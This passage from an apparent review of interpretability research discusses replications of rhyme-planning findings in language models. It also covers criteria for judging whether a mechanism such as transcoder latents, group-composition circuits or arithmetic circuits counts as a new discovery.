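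Hanna and Ameisen used transcoder circuits to find latents for the planned noun, and wrote a rule to pick them out automatically. Setting these latents to zero where a model had succeeded lowered the probability of the right article, and multiplying them by five where it had failed raised it. Both effects appeared almost entirely in cases that required "an". Boosting random latents didn't help. When they froze the other latents, boosting the noun latents no longer reliably helped, so the effect doesn't come only from a direct link between a noun like "accountant" and "an". Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which suggests that these models have part of the mechanism but don't use it reliably.

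A choice between "is" and "are" gave similar results, while the Spanish articles "el" and "la" worked less well.

Rhyming couplets are closer to the original claim. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time on 985 first lines. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the latents for the first line's rhyme and boosted those for another, at strengths they chose by hand. The 8B and 14B models then ended on the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

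To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the steered lines and from the original ones, and had the model complete both while still steering it. The new rhyme appeared about equally often, so the steered lines had not prepared for it any better than the original ones. The circuits suggest a simpler process, in which the model nears the end of the second line, attends back to the end of the first, and retrieves the sound it needs. They found some planning for short phrases such as "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets.

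The team is not independent of the original one, since Ameisen was a core contributor to the study by Lindsey and colleagues and Hanna did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme. But they used open models and released their code, so others can check the results. Their mostly negative finding on couplets also makes it less likely that they were just looking for confirmation.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) give a more positive answer. They steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters by subtracting the average activation for one rhyme from the average for another and adding the difference at a single token near the end of the first line. The models often reached the new rhyme about as reliably as they rhymed without steering. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal from 1 billion parameters upwards. Callum McDougall is an author of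 both this paper and the original, so these teams overlap too.

However, steering at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of planning. It may just change the word the model has to rhyme with, and a model that picks its rhyme at the last moment would respond the same way. Maar and colleagues' regeneration test is more relevant. They removed the last word of the second line and had the model complete the line without seeing the first. In every model, the original rhyme returned more often than chance. The topic could explain part of this, because a line about darkness may lead to "light" whether or not the model planned it.

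### Looking for the plan at the line break

In the original study, the intervention worked only at the line break before the second line. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested that position in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict the coming rhyme word from the activation at the line break. This prediction was easier in larger models. They then replaced that activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme.

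Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. Replacing its activation there at layer 33 with one from another couplet produced that couplet's rhyme in 63% of samples (95% CI 48–78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B the effect was close to zero, although probes could decode the rhyme, and the rhyme still depended on the last word of the first line. In Gemma, patching that word worked in the early layers but lost its effect around layer 30, where patching the line break became effective instead. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads.

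This is the closest independent support for the original location. It comes from two Stanford researchers who are not listed as authors on the earlier paper, and it uses only five pairs of prompts. The patch also changed a whole activation, so it shows that the line break holds information about the rhyme but not that the model has already chosen a particular word.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported in April that the effect of the original intervention reappeared at a single position in two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In September, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) pointed out that this position was wrong. The prompts had stopped just before the rhyme word, and the intervention worked only at their last token, where a change can affect the next word directly, without any plan. Random directions also had most of their effect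 at that position, although their effect was far smaller.

Jacopin therefore ended the prompts at the line break and let the models write the whole line, after registering the criteria for success. With one transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. The number of lines ending in the injected word's rhyme group rose only from 21 to 38, and the registered measure mistakenly counted a line that both began and ended with "around" as a change of rhyme. In an unregistered recount that left out lines containing the injected word, the number fell from 20 to zero. Jacopin reported both counts and labelled the second exploratory, and readers could see from the registration that the measure had been changed later.

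Jacopin had found the latents used in these interventions by the words they promote, so the interventions could have missed a plan in some other form. Jacopin then patched the entire activation at the line break, at every layer, between poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. In Gemma 2 2B, this produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4%.

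Jacopin describes planning at the line break as "not recovered" rather than refuted. This is fair because the models tested had at most 2.6 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger. These studies show that the original account doesn't apply to language models in general. Results from Gemma-3-27B support the original account's claim about the line break, but no outside group has confirmed the full route from rhyme to planned word to sentence structure in Claude.

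### Public review after publication

Follow-ups like these appear in separate papers, and smaller corrections often stay in forum posts, chat servers or private messages. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time. It would link each claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it, so that people following the claim would get a warning if one of those assumptions failed. It would also host the community's guidelines for auditing studies, and the examples they give include:

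- Test an explanation on counterfactual inputs and on kinds of data held out from the search.
- Use random or complete samples instead of favourable examples, and report the failures.
- Run the method on null baselines and check that the result gets worse.
- Follow correlations with interventions.
- For a latent that seems to represent a concept, check how often it stays inactive when the concept is present.

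Jacopin's April paper shows how passing such a checklist could create what Lan and colleagues call "a false sense of rigor". It used interventions on two models, so an auditor could have ticked the item about causal evidence, but the interventions took effect at a different position from the one in the original study. The paper's code also read the latents from the wrong point in the network, which made rhyme latents seem active when they were not. An auditor would have had to look at the details of the experiment to catch either mistake.

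Specific criticism did help with the September paper. One reviewer argued that any intervention might have the most influence at the last token, and Jacopin ran the controls with random directions to test this. Reviewers also objected that an earlier version presented improvisation as a finding, and Jacopin withdrew that claim.

Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where other researchers could see and build on such exchanges, but it has no community of users yet. They hope that a visible record of reviews and partial results would reward people for the work. They leave open who would govern the guidelines, how to enforce them, and how to check claims about the largest models, where exhaustive testing is impractical.

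## When a mechanism can be called new

A mechanism can hold up under interventions, repeated extraction and tests on fresh data and still be one that researchers already knew about. To show that it is new, researchers have to compare it with the mechanisms described in earlier publications.

### Four meanings of "new"

When researchers call a mechanism new, they may be making any of four claims, and each needs different support.

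A mechanism can be called new because the researchers did not expect it. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to choose its rhyme only at the end of the line, but found that it planned ahead. The "unknown" concepts of Peng and colleagues are new in a similar sense. To support this claim, a team needs little more than a record of what it expected. But other researchers may have expected the mechanism, so one team's surprise doesn't show that it was new to the field.

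A mechanism can be called new if nobody has described it before, as was the case with Wang and colleagues' backup name movers in 2022. This claim depends on a literature search, which can never be complete because an earlier description may use different terms or come from another field.

*A known mechanism turns up in a new model or task.* In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues described latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are most active at particular character positions within a line. Together, these latents let the model predict where the line will break. Shabalin and Piotrowski found latents with similar peaks in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, 2026). Similar activity alone doesn't show that the mechanism is the same, because Gemma might use the latents for something else.

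*A known computation gets a new description.* Nanda and colleagues had worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113 using sines and cosines. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) showed that this method is a special case of one that works for any finite group. The more general description also predicted how networks might solve many related tasks.

### A random baseline leaves out what is already known

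If a circuit scores better in a trained model than in models with random weights, training probably helped produce it, but the circuit may not be new. Induction heads would pass this test in almost any language model, and so would a circuit that contains them under another name. To support a claim of novelty, researchers also have to compare the circuit with known mechanisms.

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of model. A *benchmark model* contains everything important that is already known about a phenomenon. A *speculative model* adds a feature whose importance is uncertain. A *strawman model* is a weak null hypothesis that leaves out the known facts from which the speculative feature follows. Testing the speculative feature against a strawman model, which Rubinov calls a circular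 analysis of knowledge, almost always gives a positive result.

Rubinov's worked example is an artificial brain network with two known properties. Its regions form clusters, and some regions have more connections than others. The speculative feature is a "controllable core", a group of regions that need relatively little stimulation to become active. Rubinov measured how strong this core was in the network and in random networks of two kinds:

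| Network | What it keeps from the original | Core strength (95% interval) | p-value of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Everything | 3.02 | – |
| Benchmark | Clusters and number of connections | 3.00 (2.87–3.12) | 0.36 |
| Strawman | Number of connections only | 2.72 (2.62–2.88) | Below 0.01 |

The benchmark suggests that the core is expected given the clusters and connections. A researcher who used only the strawman would report the core as a significant discovery, and so would explain the same structure twice.

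Replication will usually expose a latent that passed a test by luck, but it won't expose this mistake. A redundant feature will appear every time because the known structure behind it is real. Rubinov evaluated studies from five recent years in ten journals and judged that 56% contained at least one circular analysis of this kind. By extrapolation, the problem may have affected more than 3,000 studies in a decade. This is one person's rough estimate, and Rubinov didn't assess how many of the main conclusions depended on the faulty analyses.

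The same test could work for circuits. Suppose a researcher proposes a ten-head circuit for continuing a list, with a faithfulness of 0.80, while random ten-head circuits average 0.05. Six of the heads are familiar previous-token and induction heads. The test would keep those six and repeatedly replace the other four with random heads. If the resulting circuits average 0.78, the four new heads add very little to what the known heads already achieve.

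Such a test measures whether a proposal adds to existing knowledge, but it doesn't check whether that knowledge is right. If two accounts fit the data equally well, the test favours the earlier one. Someone who thinks the earlier account is wrong needs an experiment for which the two predict different results. Rubinov also admits that many areas of neuroscience have no agreed benchmark model. Interpretability has no agreed benchmark for language models as a whole, but the neurons of the layer a transcoder imitates are an obvious candidate for judging its latents.

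### Transcoder latents that match neurons

Researchers adopted transcoders because individual neurons seemed too polysemantic to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked how many transcoder latents are close copies of single neurons. They examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

Comparing a latent with a neuron takes some preparation, because the MLPs in these models are *gated*. Each neuron measures its input $x$ along two directions, $g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and $u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$, and multiplies the results after passing $g$ through a nonlinear function. When $g$ is large and positive, that function changes it very little, so the neuron's value is roughly

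$$g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\right].$$

A strongly positive value therefore requires an input along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$, and a strongly negative one requires an input along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the two signs as separate units, each with its own input direction. They call a latent a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

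In the later layers of Gemma 3, neuron features made up 5.9% of latents in the 1B model and 37.1% in the 27B model. But they were active far more often than other latents, so they accounted for 57.9% and 82.8% of latent activity. They also made up at least 40% of attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder but one. They were much rarer in early layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski give two main reasons to think these latents reflect the model better than the rest do. One concerns the *Jacobian*, the matrix that describes how small changes in a layer's input change its output. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the real MLP's. The neuron features alone matched it just as well, while the remaining latents reached only about 0.05. This comparison covers only tiny changes to the input, and the team didn't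 test whether larger interventions give the same result.

The other reason is that neuron features recur when the transcoder is retrained with a different seed. The table shows how many latents in one layer of Gemma 3 4B had a close match in a second transcoder, and how many of those were neuron features. The last two columns are calculated from the first three.

| Latents in transcoder | Found with both seeds | Also neuron features | Share that are neuron features | Found with both seeds but not neuron features |
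|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 78% | 2,200 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 67% | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 62% | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 48% | 11,500 |

In the smaller transcoders, most of the repeatable latents are neuron features. This supports the idea that the two training runs found the same thing because the model contains it. But in the bottom row, with a million latents, more than half of the repeatable ones match no neuron. This casts doubt on Shabalin and Piotrowski's suggestion that neuron features may be the only consistent structure transcoders learn from the MLP. The unmatched latents could be combinations of neurons that the model uses, or regularities in the text that any transcoder would learn.

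Some latents clearly detect things that individual neurons don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The transcoder latent chosen for a phrase was most active on that phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. Even neuron features differ from the neurons they match. In the layer the researchers examined most closely, these features were active about a third as often as their neurons, so a latent may isolate one meaning of a polysemantic neuron.

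*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), by Arora and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce, builds circuits without a transcoder. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, the method applies the attribution techniques developed for transcoders directly to MLP neurons. In some settings, the resulting circuits are as sparse and faithful as those made from learned latents.

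In their own comparison, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a linear map to correct the output. This preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. The map was trained partly to preserve predictions, whereas a standard transcoder learns only to reconstruct the MLP output, so some of the neurons' advantage may come from this extra training.

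A close match between a transcoder latent and a neuron refutes the claim that the transcoder found a unit the model's neurons could not have revealed. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, seven of the eight clearest line-position latents in one layer followed the activity of a single neuron. The transcoder may still have led researchers to a neuron that nobody had studied, in which case the account of its role would be new.

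### Two accounts of group composition

Two accounts can also look like rival discoveries when they describe different properties of the same mechanism. The clearest example comes from small networks with one hidden layer rather than transformers. These networks learn *group composition*, which means combining two operations into one. In the main experiments, each operation is a permutation of five items, and the network must predict which of the 120 possible permutations results from applying one after the other.

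Chughtai and colleagues explained these networks with *representations*, which assign a matrix to each operation so that combining operations corresponds to multiplying matrices. In their account, the network turns the inputs $a$ and $b$ into matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

$$\text{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1}).$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In this setting it is largest for the identity matrix, which appears when $c = ab$. For addition on a circle, the matrices are rotations, and the method reduces to the known one for modular addition, with the score $2\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, where $\omega$ sets the size of each step.

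Chughtai and colleagues said they knew of no earlier description of the general algorithm. They found that the scores predicted by two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in one network's outputs, and that removing the rest did not increase its loss.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron takes only a few distinct values, which correspond to *cosets*, sets of permutations that share some property. One coset contains every permutation that sends item 1 to position 5.

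A neuron can test whether the combined permutation belongs to that set by adding two numbers. One depends on where the first permutation sends item 1, and the other on which position the second permutation sends to 5. If these positions are the same, the numbers add to zero. If not, the sum isn't zero, and the network can rule out any answer that sends 1 to 5. The network can compute the whole combined permutation from many such tests.

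Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that didn't fit this pattern, and 126 of 128 networks kept their accuracy. They also predicted that the networks would work better with a function that keeps both positive and negative sums, because the negative sums that ReLU discards are as informative here as the positive ones. This prediction doesn't follow from the representation account. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, without retraining, the average loss fell. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the simplest case, where the "matrix" is a single number that records whether a permutation is even or odd. They argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fitted both accounts.

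Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. For permutations of five items, the most common representation uses matrices that act on four-dimensional space. They contain five evenly spaced vectors that the matrices merely exchange with one another. Each neuron uses a pair of these vectors, $b$ and $b'$, and a complete group of neurons covers every pair. Together they give a possible answer $z$ for the inputs $x$ and $y$ the score

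$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})\,b'\;\text{ReLU}\big[a^{\top}(b-b')\big],$$

where $a$ is a fixed vector. If $z$ is correct, $\rho(x^{-1}zy^{-1})$ is the identity matrix, and the product $b^{\top}b'$ is largest when $b = b'$. But then $b - b'$ is zero, so the ReLU removes exactly those terms. For a wrong answer, the matrix moves some vectors onto others. Large products then appear in terms that the ReLU may keep, and because of the minus sign they lower the score.

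Both earlier descriptions seemed right because a neuron's input weights have this form exactly when they show both the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues found and the one that Stander and colleagues found. The new account also solved a puzzle in the earlier results, where networks learned one representation far more often than another with matrices of the same size. The more common one needs only five vectors and therefore 25 neurons, whereas the other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

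Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by using each to prove a lower bound on a trained network's accuracy. The proof starts from an idealised network that follows the account exactly, then bounds how far the real network's outputs can differ. If the idealised network scores the right answer above the others by more than that difference, the real one must also be right. With a good explanation, computing the lower bound should be quicker than checking every input.

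Wu and colleagues used the new account to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. The coset account gave a bound of 0% for all of them. For about half of the networks, the new account also failed to give a useful bound, and the researchers found that the weights in many of these lacked the structure it requires. The reconciliation is therefore well supported for only about half of the networks. The failure of the coset proof is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Wu and colleagues concede that they may have been too pessimistic when they converted that account into a proof.

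Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account couldn't be true. The results pointed in the same direction as before, so the interventions did not distinguish the coset account from the alternatives. Lan and colleagues use this dispute as their main argument for auditing interpretability studies. It also shows why a claim of novelty needs a direct comparison with earlier accounts. Wu and colleagues' description is new because it explains how the neurons fit together and makes predictions that the two earlier accounts did not.

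### Do the accounts of arithmetic conflict?

Researchers have proposed at least three accounts of how language models do arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe a collection of *heuristics*, in which each neuron recognises a pattern in the numbers and promotes the answers that fit it. Lindsey and colleagues found latents that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. A third account uses trigonometry. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons, all in one MLP layer, whose activity rises and falls periodically as the numbers increase.

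Part of the difference is only in the description. Suppose a latent has the value 1 when the sum $s$ ends in 5 and 0 otherwise. This looks like a table entry, but it is also exactly equal to a sum of waves:

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(s-5)}{10}\right).$$

If $s$ ends in 5, every cosine is 1, so the average is 1, and for any other last digit the cosines cancel. Finding periodic activity therefore doesn't rule out a lookup table. A lookup entry can also count as a heuristic, since it recognises a pattern and promotes matching answers.

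The accounts would conflict if they differed on what the model stores and combines. Ten unrelated answer latents, one for each last digit, would need about ten directions in the residual stream. A model could instead identify the digit from a wave of period 2, which distinguishes odd sums from even ones, and a wave of period 5. Together these need only three directions. Feucht and colleagues found that their 28 neurons write to a small number of directions, which fits shared waves better than separate latents.

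Ablation could distinguish the two mechanisms more clearly. If the model relies on those two waves, removing the one with period 2 should make it confuse digits that are five apart, so that 36 + 59 might become 90 instead of 95. The same kind of error should appear for many different numbers. Removing a lookup entry for 6 and 9 should cause errors only in problems with those last digits.

In three open transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found latents that matched the neurons identified by Feucht and colleagues. When they ablated those latents' contributions, addition accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. The units that one researcher describes as waves can therefore be the same ones that another finds as transcoder latents. But this result concerns Llama, while Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude, and the two models may add differently.

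### Criteria for a claim of novelty

No published standard covers all of these problems. The following list is a synthesis of the work above and of the tests in earlier sections:

1. **Name the kind of novelty.** Say whether the mechanism was unexpected, previously undescribed, already known elsewhere, or newly described.
2. **Search for earlier descriptions.** Look for the computation as well as its name, and include work on other models and in other fields.
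3. **Compare it with the strongest known account.** A random baseline is not enough. For a latent, the comparison should include single neurons. For a circuit, it should include the known heads.
4. **Show a functional difference.** Find an experiment for which the new account and the old one predict different results.
5. **Pass a fresh test.** Make that prediction before running the experiment on inputs or models that played no part in the search.
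6. **State which alternatives remain.** If several accounts still fit, report them all.

The fourth criterion is often the hardest to meet, because an intervention can work even when the proposed mechanism is wrong. McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, gives the example of foul air, which many people in the nineteenth century thought caused disease. Bad smells did predict outbreaks, and better sanitation often improved health, but both facts also fitted the theory that germs were responsible. More observations of the same kind couldn't settle the question. McCormick asks researchers who claim a mechanism to do at least one of three things: state the assumptions that single it out, run a test that separates it from its rivals, or describe the explanations that remain.

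Two claims about language models illustrate the criteria. The first is that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. The second, made by Gurnee and colleagues in July 2026, is that a language model has a "global workspace", a term from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes selected information available to many specialised processes at once. The table lists the evidence that would support the second claim as a new finding.

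| Criterion | Rhyme planning | Global workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of novelty | Unexpected, and a newly described route in one model | Could be a new mechanism, or a new description of how transformers share information |
| Earlier descriptions | Earlier studies had reported planning in language models | Workspace theories of the brain, and work on the residual stream |
| Strongest known account | The model looks back for the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line | Every layer can already read what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream |
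| Functional difference | Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" changed the middle of the line | Some information reaches many later processes, while other information in the same stream does not |
| Fresh test | Injected words ended the line in 70% of 25 random poems; results in other models are mixed | Researchers predict which information will be shared, then check on new tasks and models |
| Remaining alternatives | How often Claude plans without intervention is uncertain | Components that almost every task needs could look like a workspace |

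By these criteria, what is new in the rhyme-planning account is the route it describes in Claude, not planning itself.

For the workspace claim, the most important comparison is with the residual stream. Every transformer has this shared channel by design, and it would already explain a finding that many components read the same information. Rubinov discusses a similar case in neuroscience, where some researchers have proposed that a core of highly connected brain regions supports a global workspace. The existence of such a core follows from clusters and well-connected regions that were already known. A more convincing test in a transformer would start with two pieces of information that are equally easy to read from the residual stream. If only one of them affects many unrelated tasks, and an intervention can make the other do the same, the shared channel alone would not explain the difference.
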